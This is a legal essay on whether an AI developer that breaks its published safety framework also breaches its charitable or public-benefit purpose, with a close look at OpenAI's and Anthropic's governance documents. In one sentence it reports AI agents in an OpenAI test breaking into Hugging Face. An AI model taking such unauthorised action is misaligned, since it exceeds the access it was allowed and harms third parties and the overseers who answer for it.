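# Whether Breaching a Published AI Safety Framework Breaches a Charitable Purpose or Public Benefit

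## Safety frameworks, charities and public benefit corporations

An AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and the safeguards it will put in place before it trains or releases a model that has them. Some of these developers also have a legal purpose beyond profit. OpenAI began as a charity, and a charity still controls it. OpenAI's business arm and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose founding documents name a benefit to the public. The legal question is whether a developer with such a purpose also breaches it by breaking its framework.

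Suppose that a developer's framework requires a tested safeguard against misuse before the company releases any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Tests show that the company's new model could do so, but the safeguard is not ready. A rival is close to launching its own model, and the chief executive approves the release anyway. A former employee accuses the company of betraying its legal purpose. The company broke its own rule, but whether it also broke the law depends on factors such as its legal form, the wording of its founding documents and how much its directors knew when they allowed the release. It also matters who sues, because the law lets very few people bring such a claim. No court is known to have decided such a case.

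### What a safety framework contains

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In most of these frameworks, the developer describes the capabilities that would make a model count as dangerous (capability thresholds), sets out the corresponding safeguards, and names the people who decide whether those safeguards are good enough. The developer usually also reserves some right to depart from them.

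OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. For example, a model reaches High in the first area if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Before OpenAI deploys a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A Critical model opens a new route to such harm and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards are. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the first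 of its models to do so.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the final decision and may do so without the group. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board, can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. So a chief executive who overrides the advisers does not breach the framework by that alone. Deploying a High model without sufficient safeguards would breach it, but the chief executive also judges first whether the safeguards are sufficient.

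As an exception, OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. In the example above, the fear that a rival will launch soon would not be enough to invoke this exception.

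These terms may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, a month after AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to the same article, the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring is about 20% of computing power, which gives some idea of the resources a safeguard can require. In May, OpenAI published a separate document with a similar name, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026). It explains how OpenAI's practices line up with new laws in California and the European Union, but the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how OpenAI manages the most serious risks.

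Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, is described as voluntary and now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its current protections, which include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), limits on who may bypass the classifiers, and security controls. The more demanding industry recommendation is that a developer should make a strong argument that its users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for this threshold but does not guarantee it, and it declines to commit unilaterally to the industry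 recommendations as a whole.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects part of the board, must also approve. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has a clear lead over every competitor or if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures themselves.

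This makes a breach harder to identify at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic would not necessarily break its policy by releasing a model that fell short of its industry-wide recommendations. It would break the policy if, for example, it dropped its present protections against weapons misuse or failed to publish the required report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Breaches also differ in seriousness. On its public page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short of the first version, all identified by October 2024. It finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step, so the results could have understated what the model could do. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal in every case. Although this is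 the company's assessment of itself, a three-day delay is hard to describe as a betrayal of a public purpose. Anyone who argues that every departure from a framework breaches the company's purpose has to treat the late test and the unsafeguarded weapons model alike, which counts against the argument.

Both companies let employees report suspected breaches and promise to correct the ones they confirm. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its procedures roughly once a year. Neither gives outsiders a right to enforce its framework. A critic who wants a court to intervene must therefore rely on some other legal duty, which might come from the company's stated purpose.

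### Charities, public benefit corporations and directors' duties

To create a corporation in Delaware, where much of American company law originates, the founders file a certificate of incorporation, often called the charter. It states the corporation's purpose, which for an ordinary business is usually to carry on any lawful activity. The "OpenAI Charter" is a statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018, not a certificate of incorporation.

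A nonprofit corporation may earn money, but it has no owners who can take the profits and must keep them for its own purposes. Not every nonprofit is a charity; a golf club can be a nonprofit that exists for its members. A charity has a charitable purpose, one the law recognises as benefiting the public, such as education, health or the relief of poverty. The law commits the charity's property to that purpose. Its directors often have wide discretion over how to pursue it, but they may not spend the money on something else just because they now prefer it.

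A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a business with stockholders. It can pay them dividends, and its shares can trade on an exchange. Unlike an ordinary corporation, it names a public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Delaware law requires the directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of other people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The directors may legitimately pursue profit, and the company's property does not belong to the public in any sense. This is a weaker commitment than a charity's, a difference people tend to blur when they call both kinds of organisation "mission-driven".

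Directors of all these corporations owe fiduciary duties, the duties of a person who manages something on behalf of others. There are two main ones:

- The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and pay proper attention before they decide. A board that approved the release of a dangerous model without asking for the test results could breach it.
- The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the corporation ahead of their own interests and to act in good faith. A director who backed the release to raise the price of his own shares could breach it, and so could one who knew of a legal duty and deliberately ignored it.

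Neither duty requires directors to make the right decision. Courts generally defer to an honest, informed decision even if it turns out badly, so a release that looks reckless can be lawful. The duty of loyalty differs by kind of corporation. A charity's directors serve its charitable purpose, an ordinary company's directors serve the company for the benefit of its stockholders, and a PBC's directors must balance their three interests.

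### Which developers have a public purpose

OpenAI has two bodies with a public purpose. The parent is a nonprofit, incorporated in Delaware in 2015 and now called the OpenAI Foundation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. The business, OpenAI Group, became a PBC in October 2025. The Foundation then held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

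The Foundation's control rests on its power over OpenAI Group's directors, not on the size of that stake. The Foundation alone appoints them, and it can remove them, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board and can halt a release. OpenAI Group is also an unusual PBC because, on safety and security, its directors must consider only the mission and not the stockholders' financial interests.

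A single model release by OpenAI can therefore raise two separate complaints. One is that OpenAI Group's directors breached their duties by releasing the model. The other is that the Foundation's directors, who run a charity, failed to use their power to stop the release. The evidence for each complaint could differ, since the Foundation's directors might not have known what the company's managers knew.

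Anthropic's structure is simpler because it is a PBC with no charity above it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose its board but, despite its name, does not turn Anthropic's assets into charitable property. So a complaint about an Anthropic release has to rest on the duties of a PBC's directors.

Google and Meta also publish safety frameworks, but breaching them would not breach a legal commitment to a public benefit. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are ordinary business corporations, and neither has a certificate that makes such a commitment. If Meta released a model in breach of its framework, investors might claim that it had misled them, and a regulator might act if a statute covered the release.

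Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, once had such a purpose but gave it up. Musk incorporated it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". According to The Decoder, Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of how well the company was keeping to this purpose, and a public report. xAI ended its benefit corporation status in May 2024. CNBC reported the change the following year, citing records at Nevada's secretary of state, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Few people had noticed, and Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the public benefit corporations in May 2025, as did Transformer that October.

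A company's owners can therefore vote to remove a public benefit, subject to state rules on the majority required, but a charity's directors cannot vote to free its existing assets from their charitable purpose.

### Who can enforce the duties

A charity's beneficiary is the public, which cannot practically go to court as a body, so American states have the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, represent it. The Delaware Department of Justice describes its attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general also has authority because OpenAI has its headquarters and assets in that state. A few other people can sue over particular duties. For example, some donors can sue over a restricted gift, which is a donation that the charity agreed to use only for a specific purpose.

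| Duty | Who may enforce it | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a charity's assets for its charitable purpose | Attorney general; in some states, a director of the charity | Stop the misuse, restore the assets, remove directors; in extreme cases, move the assets to another charity |
| Care and loyalty of a charity's directors | Attorney general; in some states, a fellow director | Undo a decision, make directors repay losses, remove directors |
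| Terms of a restricted gift | Attorney general; some donors | Use the gift as agreed or, in some cases, return it |
| Balancing duty of a PBC's directors | Stockholders with enough shares (generally 2% between them) | Stop or undo a decision; rarely, money from directors |
| Care and loyalty of a PBC's directors | The company through its board; stockholders suing on its behalf | Stop or undo a decision; compensation paid to the company |

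Some states, including California, let a charity's director sue, but OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so it is less certain that its directors could.

The table does not include the former employee in the example. An outsider can still ask an attorney general to act. Fortune reported that former OpenAI employees and charities petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose and block its planned restructuring. The attorney general decides whether to go to court and may prefer to negotiate or do nothing.

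After a release, a court can still order a company to switch off public access to a model that runs on the company's own computers, but no order can recover copies that people have already downloaded. Compensation is also a poor remedy, because a charity or PBC may lose no money from a release that endangers other people, and may well profit from it.

The Foundation is the OpenAI Group stockholder with the strongest reason to object to an unsafe release. It has enough shares to sue, though it would hardly need to, since it can remove the company's directors. But when the restructuring took effect, the Foundation and the company had virtually identical boards, as Transformer noted. Only Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the SSC, sits on the Foundation's board and not the company's. OpenAI agreed with Delaware that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including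 Kolter, would not sit on the company's board. Even then, most of the Foundation directors who would have to challenge a release could be the same people who had allowed it as directors of the company.

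## What a mission to benefit all of humanity legally requires

Anyone who claims that a release betrayed a company's purpose has to start with the binding wording of that purpose, which is in the certificate of incorporation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed theirs.

### The purposes in the certificates

OpenAI's nonprofit filed its first certificate in December 2015 and included the text in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) to California's charity regulator. The certificate states that the nonprofit's specific purpose was "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It adds that this technology "will benefit the public" and that the nonprofit will seek to make it open source, meaning free for anyone to copy and change, "when applicable". The certificate does not mention safety. If anything, the open-source clause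 would help a board that wanted to publish a powerful model, although "when applicable" leaves room to refuse.

OpenAI's amended certificate, filed in April 2020, gives the nonprofit's purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". This wording is quoted in Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), in which law professors, AI researchers, charities and former OpenAI employees opposed the company's restructuring plan. The phrase does not mention safety either, though a court would read it together with the rest of the certificate. The amendment also changed the purpose from an activity, funding technology, to an outcome that depends partly on AI that other companies build.

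OpenAI Group's certificate of October 2025 names the same mission as its public benefit, as OpenAI had agreed in its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). The certificate also contains the rule that bars directors from considering stockholders' profits in safety decisions, but that rule does not specify how safe a model must be. Directors who consider only the mission may still approve a risky release if the mission permits it.

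Anthropic's purpose includes the word "responsibly", which OpenAI's mission lacks. Willison (2026), a programmer who compared copies of Anthropic's certificates, found that the 2021 version committed the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. Later versions keep "responsibly" but change the goal to "the long term benefit of humanity". Unlike OpenAI's mission, which covers only the result, Anthropic's purpose therefore also covers how the company works.

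### Delaware's definition of a public benefit

Delaware lets a public benefit corporation (PBC) choose almost any benefit. Section 362 of the state's General Corporation Law defines a public benefit as "a positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on one or more categories of people, entities, communities or interests, other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. Its examples include medical, scientific and technological effects.

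Because of the words in brackets, preventing harm counts as a public benefit in itself. The directors of a company that withholds a dangerous model can therefore claim to be promoting the benefit in its certificate, even though nobody gets a new product. But the definition does not rank prevention above improvement, so directors who release the model to speed up medical research can make the same claim.

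A PBC needs to benefit only one category of people, so OpenAI Group's purpose is far broader than the law requires. OpenAI could have added a narrower benefit, such as preventing AI-assisted biological attacks. A release without safeguards against such attacks would then have been much harder to defend. While the attorneys general were reviewing the restructuring, Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* urged OpenAI to explain in the new company's certificate what it means for AI to be safe and to benefit everyone. The mission OpenAI Group adopted is as general as before.

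Under section 362, a PBC also exists to operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner", so a form of responsibility applies to OpenAI Group too, even though the word is not in its mission. But under the statute, a PBC achieves this by balancing the three interests that its directors must weigh, so a court might not treat responsibility as a separate duty.

### How courts read a purpose clause

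Courts in Delaware and California read a certificate and a nonprofit's charitable purpose much as they read a contract, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words. According to the cases that Not for Private Gain cites, a Delaware court applies the plain meaning and considers outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous, while a California court considers outside evidence whenever it supports a meaning that the words could reasonably have.

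There is plenty of outside evidence about OpenAI's mission:

- The founding announcement by OpenAI (2015) gave the goal of advancing AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole".
- The founders agreed in 2015 that "safety should be a first-class requirement", according to Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal judge's ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.
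- In the 2017 registration form, OpenAI told California that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible.
- The OpenAI Charter of 2018 states the mission in almost the same words as the amended certificate and promises an attempt to build "safe and beneficial AGI" (artificial general intelligence).
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that the nonprofit's directors must further its mission of "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial".
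- An affiliated company's founding agreement, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), describes the nonprofit's mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity".

The OpenAI Charter is probably the most useful of these. OpenAI published it two years before amending the certificate, so it is good evidence of what the new wording meant. The founders' 2015 agreement is weaker evidence because it concerns wording that OpenAI has since replaced. The 2023 agreement could help either side, because it shows that OpenAI understood its mission to include safety, but also that its lawyers knew how to write "safe" into a mission when they wanted to. OpenAI has since dropped the safety language from the mission statement in its tax filings, as Gioino (2026) reported, though a tax filing does not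 amend a certificate. A safety framework might also help interpret the mission, but a board can rewrite the framework at any time.

In Delaware, a critic could use this evidence only after showing that the mission is ambiguous, and a broad phrase is not necessarily ambiguous. A gift "to my cousin John" is ambiguous if the giver has two cousins called John, but a gift "to help the sick" is clear even though it leaves many choices open. OpenAI could argue that its mission is also clear and that the directors decide how to pursue it. A critic could reply that "benefits" could mean either that a technology's likely gains exceed its likely harms, or that it also avoids any serious risk of disaster. If the court agreed that both meanings were reasonable, it would look at the outside evidence.

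Delaware's approach would normally apply, because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. But Gonzalez Rogers applied California law to whether Musk could sue, partly because the nonprofit's charitable assets and main activities are in California. A critic would have good reason to sue in California if possible.

### Why charity law accepts broad purposes

A private trust "for the benefit of humanity" would not be valid. A private trust needs identifiable beneficiaries, because somebody must be able to go to court if the trustee misuses the property. The classic case is *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1805), in which a woman had left property for whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" the bishop chose. The English court held that these purposes went beyond charity and that nobody could enforce the trust, so the property passed to her relatives.

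A charitable trust avoids this problem because the attorney general can enforce it for the public. The court needs to know only that the purpose is charitable, not what each person's share is. American courts often consult the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. As Gonzalez Rogers explained, charitable purposes under the third edition include the advancement of knowledge and "other purposes that are beneficial to the community". The Restatement sets no fixed standard for what benefits a community, because that changes with time and place. A donor can also let the trustee choose the specific charitable purpose.

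By that standard, a mission to benefit all of humanity is almost certainly valid. But Gonzalez Rogers did not decide what the mission requires of OpenAI. Musk claimed that he had donated on condition that OpenAI stay open source and nonprofit, and she ruled that this was a factual dispute for trial.

The mission's breadth makes it valid but also hard to enforce. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California nonprofit that existed to run a hospital wanted to lease the building to someone else and spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The court held that the nonprofit could not abandon the hospital. In a passage that Not for Private Gain quotes, the court explained that the issue was "not the desirability of the new use" but whether the use fit the charity's purpose. In that case, California's attorney general could point to a hospital that the charity was about to give up.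 To challenge an AI release under OpenAI's mission, he would have to show that the release was bad for humanity, which requires predictions about medicine, crime and the behaviour of rival companies.

### Releasing a model now or waiting

Suppose the model in the earlier example, which could help an amateur make a biological weapon, also speeds up drug research. The missing safeguard needs three more months of work. The company's scientists estimate that releasing the model now would save 2,000 lives by bringing new treatments forward. They also estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will use the unprotected model during those months to start an outbreak that kills a million people.

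Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives 1,000 expected deaths, which is fewer than the 2,000 lives saved. On these invented figures, the release benefits humanity on balance. But if the chance of an outbreak is 1 in 400, the expected deaths rise to 2,500 and waiting is better. Nobody can measure such a small probability well enough to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 400, so two honest boards could read the same test results and make opposite decisions. A board could also reject this calculation and wait because an outbreak cannot be undone.

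OpenAI's own statements support both decisions. In a 2023 essay quoted in Not for Private Gain, OpenAI wrote that AGI could "elevate humanity" by helping to create abundance and new scientific knowledge, but would also bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". In its 2017 registration form, OpenAI also promised both safe AI and widely shared benefits. So even if a court considered the outside evidence, it might not find a clear answer. The release would still breach the company's framework, but this would not prove that the release failed to benefit humanity.

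The answer changes if the mission is to ensure that AGI "safely" benefits all of humanity. Safety then becomes a requirement of its own, and the board can no longer justify an unsafe release by pointing to the treatments. It has to argue that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths is safe. People call cars and medicines safe even though they carry some risk, but few people would use the word for a risk this large. The argument would be much easier if the chance were one in a billion, so "safely" would not rule out every risky release.

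"Responsibly" concerns the company's conduct, so a court would ask whether the company tested the model properly and looked for less dangerous ways to achieve the same benefit, such as giving the model only to hospitals and drug companies until the safeguard was ready. That restricted release would preserve much of the medical benefit at lower risk, so a company that never considered it would look irresponsible even if its estimates turned out to be right. A company that released the model to everyone after carefully considering the alternatives would have a better defence, though it would still have to explain why it could not wait three months.

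Anthropic's reference to the "long term" also favours waiting, because a three-month delay matters little over decades. But its directors could point to the founders' belief that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). They would have a weaker case if they argued that a purpose to "develop and maintain" AI does not cover its release, since AI can hardly benefit humanity if nobody uses it.

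Anthropic's purpose is worded more strictly, but its directors may weigh it against profit, which OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to do in safety decisions. It is therefore unclear which company's purpose would be easier to enforce against a risky release.

### How demanding "ensure" is

Some of OpenAI's critics think its mission is stricter than the example suggests. Not for Private Gain argues that a court should hold OpenAI to the plain text, under which building AGI is only a means to benefiting humanity. The letter quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who said in 2019 that the "true mission is for AGI to go well for humanity". After the restructuring, Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) added that the mission might sometimes require OpenAI to stop competing. The word "ensure" seems to support this argument because it ordinarily means to make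 certain, not just to try, and a board that knowingly accepts a chance of disaster has not made certain that AGI will benefit humanity.

The critics are right that nothing in the phrase commits OpenAI to build or release any particular model, so directors cannot defend a release merely by saying that OpenAI exists to build AGI. But the critics' argument relies on too strict a reading of "ensure". Read literally, the word would make the mission impossible to fulfil, because OpenAI cannot guarantee that its rivals' AI benefits humanity. Waiting would not guarantee a good outcome either, since patients might die for lack of new treatments. A court is more likely to read "ensure" as a duty to work seriously towards the outcome. It would probably also read "all of humanity" as humanity as a whole, because almost every technology harms somebody.

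If OpenAI's mission did not extend to its present models, the charity would have no charitable reason to be involved in building them. That is a problem for any defender of the release who argues that the mission does not cover the new model because it falls short of AGI. The OpenAI Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Even a loose reading of the mission has limits. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a case about a family's charitable foundation, Delaware's Supreme Court held that an action exceeds a charity's powers if it poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals. If the chance of an outbreak in the example were 1 in 10, the expected deaths would be 100,000, and no honest disagreement about the estimates could make 2,000 saved lives outweigh them. Directors would also step outside the mission if they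 approved the release only to raise the share price and never asked whether it would benefit anyone. An enforcer would not need charity law's separate limits on harmful activities in either situation. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 400, the mission's wording alone would probably not be enough to condemn the release.

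## Whether a board's safety policy becomes part of the legal purpose

A safety framework could supply the detail that a broad mission lacks. If the Preparedness Framework's safeguard requirements were legally part of OpenAI's mission, a court could decide whether the company had met them without having to weigh the benefits of an early release against its dangers. Whether a framework has this effect depends mainly on who adopted it and whether a document with more legal authority refers to it.

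### The order of authority in a corporation

The rules that govern a Delaware corporation form a hierarchy, and each kind of rule must be consistent with the ones above it.

| Rule | What it usually covers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| State statute | What corporations may do and what directors owe | The legislature |
| Certificate of incorporation | Purpose, classes of shares, special limits on directors | In a business, the board and then a stockholder vote; in a nonprofit, normally the board alone |
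| Bylaws | Meetings, elections, officers, committees | Stockholders, and also the board if the certificate allows it; in a nonprofit, usually the board |
| Board resolution | Particular decisions and the powers of committees | The board |
| Company policy | How staff should do their work | Whoever adopted it, either the board or managers |

Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Centaur Partners v. National Intergroup* (1990) that a bylaw has no effect if it conflicts with the certificate. A board policy ranks below a bylaw, so it cannot change the purpose stated in the certificate.

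The hierarchy also limits how far current directors can bind their successors. In *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998), a company fighting a takeover adopted a rule that would have stopped newly elected directors, for six months, from removing its main takeover defence. Delaware's Supreme Court struck the rule down because a limit on the board's basic powers belongs in the certificate. Delaware has since let companies agree to some such limits in contracts with stockholders. But if a board merely resolved never to release a model without certain safeguards, the next board could repeal the resolution.

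### Where the two frameworks rank

The Preparedness Framework is at the bottom of this hierarchy. OpenAI's leadership decides on changes to the framework after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, much as it does for releases. The board can reverse the leadership's decision, but the framework is closer to a management policy than to a board policy.

The framework also leaves much of its meaning to staff. The advisory group decides whether the framework covers a model in ambiguous cases, and OpenAI warns that its examples of safeguards are not "a definitive checklist". OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level in September 2026 without the update, as Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out. The lapse is embarrassing, but a company's stated expectation is hard to enforce as a duty.

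The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has a firmer legal basis. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in a unanimous written consent, which is a form of board resolution. Not For Private Gain has urged OpenAI to publish this consent. If the consent requires the committee to apply the Preparedness Framework, the framework has the board's authority behind it. Even so, the board could replace the consent without changing the purpose in the certificate.

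Anthropic's policy ranks higher than OpenAI's because Anthropic's board formally approved the first version, as the company announced at the time. Under the current version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must also publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed.

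Still, Anthropic calls the policy a "living document", and it issued five versions between February and July 2026. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, interprets the policy where judgement is needed, whereas a court has the final say on what a certificate means. Anthropic has made its public benefit purpose harder to avoid than the policy. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which describes the company's filing for a stock-market listing, directors would have to follow the provisions on that purpose even if the trust's special shares passed to someone with no commitment to the mission.

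### Naming a policy in the certificate

The surest way to make a safety policy binding is to refer to it in the certificate. Delaware's corporation statute lets a certificate include any provision for managing the company that does not conflict with state law. A provision can depend on facts outside the certificate, as long as the certificate clearly explains how those facts apply. A certificate could therefore forbid the directors from releasing any model that does not meet the company's published safety framework. A critic would then only have to show that the provision exists and that the directors broke it.

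The drafters would have to decide which version of the framework applies. If the certificate named the version of April 2025, every later improvement would need a stockholder vote. If it named the framework "as amended from time to time", managers could weaken it the day before a release. A sensible compromise would let the company strengthen the framework freely but require an independent body, such as the SSC, to approve any weakening.

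Not For Private Gain (2025) proposed something similar while the attorneys general were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring. It called for the new company's certificate to state that directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission and the OpenAI Charter, ahead of stockholders' interests. It argued that the nonprofit's power to dismiss directors for putting profit first would not be enough, because their replacements would have the same legal duty to consider profit and might have to make the same choice.

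OpenAI Group's certificate partly ties safety decisions to the company's legal purpose, since directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters. But neither its stated public benefit nor Anthropic's mentions a safety framework, and no developer is known to have put one in its certificate.

### OpenAI's former operating agreement

OpenAI once came closer to making a set of safety principles binding, through the operating agreement of its business, which was a limited liability company (LLC) until October 2025. An operating agreement is an LLC's main governing document, a contract that sets out the rights and duties of its owners and managers. Delaware gives an LLC much more freedom than a corporation to decide what duties its managers owe.

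Not For Private Gain quotes the central clause of OpenAI's agreement. Under that clause, the company existed to advance the nonprofit's mission, and its duty to that mission and to the principles in the OpenAI Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The full agreement was not public, but the 2023 agreement for Aestas, the affiliated company, has the same words on its cover. On the same cover, OpenAI warned investors that the company might never make a profit. A similar notice, which a forum user reproduced in *Investing in OpenAI Global, LLC is a high-risk investment*, advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

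The clause mattered because the OpenAI Charter had little legal force of its own. OpenAI's declaration in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" does not by itself create an enforceable duty. The operating agreement gave the Charter's principles legal force by making them part of a contract. The nonprofit controlled the business through a management company, so the attorneys general could hold the nonprofit's directors responsible if they let the business ignore the agreement.

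Suppose OpenAI had released the model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon while this agreement was in force. Releasing it without the safeguard would arguably have violated the OpenAI Charter's principle of avoiding enabling uses of AI that harm humanity, and the directors could not have defended the release by citing the revenue. They could still have argued that an early release would help patients, because the clause ranked the mission above profit but did not specify what the mission required.

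The breach of the Preparedness Framework would have added little to the case. The clause did not mention the framework, so the critic's complaint would have rested on the danger of the release. The agreement gave legal force to a set of general principles rather than to a safety framework, and no developer is known to have come closer to making a framework legally binding.

OpenAI gave up the arrangement in 2025. In May, it announced that the LLC would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) under the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would be able to dismiss the new company's directors, but Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* noted that this power would not change the directors' legal duties while they were in office.

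Since the restructuring took effect in October, the directors' duties have depended on Delaware's PBC statute and the new certificate. The mission used to outrank profit in every decision, but now does so only in decisions about safety and security. That rule refers to the mission but not to the OpenAI Charter's principles. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* describes the Charter as still binding, but its force now comes from OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general, including a promise in the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) to publish it.

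### Declaring that a charity's assets serve a policy

A charity can also bind its property by declaring what the property is for. Charities, labour leaders and foundations relied on this principle in the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which asked California's attorney general to sue OpenAI. They quoted the nonprofit's first certificate, under which its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes stated there. They also cited *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County* (1953) to argue that a charity may not use existing assets for a purpose it adopts later.

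The petitioners were advocates, and their use of the case against OpenAI is disputable. Even if they are right, the principle does not help anyone enforce a safety framework, because the certificate dedicates the property to the charity's purposes, and a framework is one of the methods the organisation later chose for pursuing them.

A critic could argue instead that the framework is itself a declaration of trust. The critic would have to show that:

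- the charity identified particular property
- it intended to put that property under a lasting, enforceable duty
- the duty served a charitable purpose
- the people who made the declaration had the authority to bind the charity.

The Preparedness Framework sets conditions for releasing models but does not set aside any property. OpenAI's plan to keep revising it also suggests that nobody meant it to be permanent.

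A differently worded document might create a legally binding purpose. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation's board resolved to hold $1 billion of its shares permanently in trust for research on preventing AI-assisted biological attacks. If a later board spent the proceeds on advertising ChatGPT, the attorney general would have a strong case. But the resolution would control only those assets, and OpenAI Group could still release a model without the safeguard.

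This argument is weaker still against Anthropic, which is not a charity. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. That pledge identifies some property, but it does not make the Responsible Scaling Policy a condition on how Anthropic uses the rest of its assets. Promises to particular donors raise a separate question, because a donor may have given money in return for one.

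### Using a policy as evidence of the purpose

A safety policy that binds no one can still influence a case if it helps a court interpret the purpose. In Delaware, a critic would have to show first that the certificate is ambiguous, and then that the policy reveals what the certificate's wording meant when the company adopted that wording.

The timing makes the Preparedness Framework better evidence against OpenAI Group than against the nonprofit. The nonprofit adopted its present mission in April 2020, more than three years before OpenAI published its first framework. OpenAI Group adopted the same mission in October 2025, six months after the current framework came out. A court could infer that the people who approved the new certificate expected the company to guard against severe harm. But it would have much less basis for inferring that they meant the mission to include every reporting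 requirement in the framework.

In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) explained its mission using the definition of artificial general intelligence from one of its policy documents, the OpenAI Charter. Having relied on the Charter to define a key term, the company would struggle to argue that a court should ignore the Charter's statements about safety. The Preparedness Framework is a harder case. OpenAI calls it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, which suggests that it matters to the mission, but adds that it includes practices beyond what the law currently requires.

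The Responsible Scaling Policy could help show what Anthropic means by developing AI "responsibly". But a critic who relied on the policy would have to accept all of it as evidence. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and says the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the policy requires, are "not hard commitments". Its directors could cite those passages to argue that the company has always understood responsible development to leave room to change course.

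### Delaware cases on broken policies and promises

No known Delaware decision holds that directors breach their duties merely because their company broke its own safety policy. Several decisions about other standards and promises suggest how a court would approach the question.

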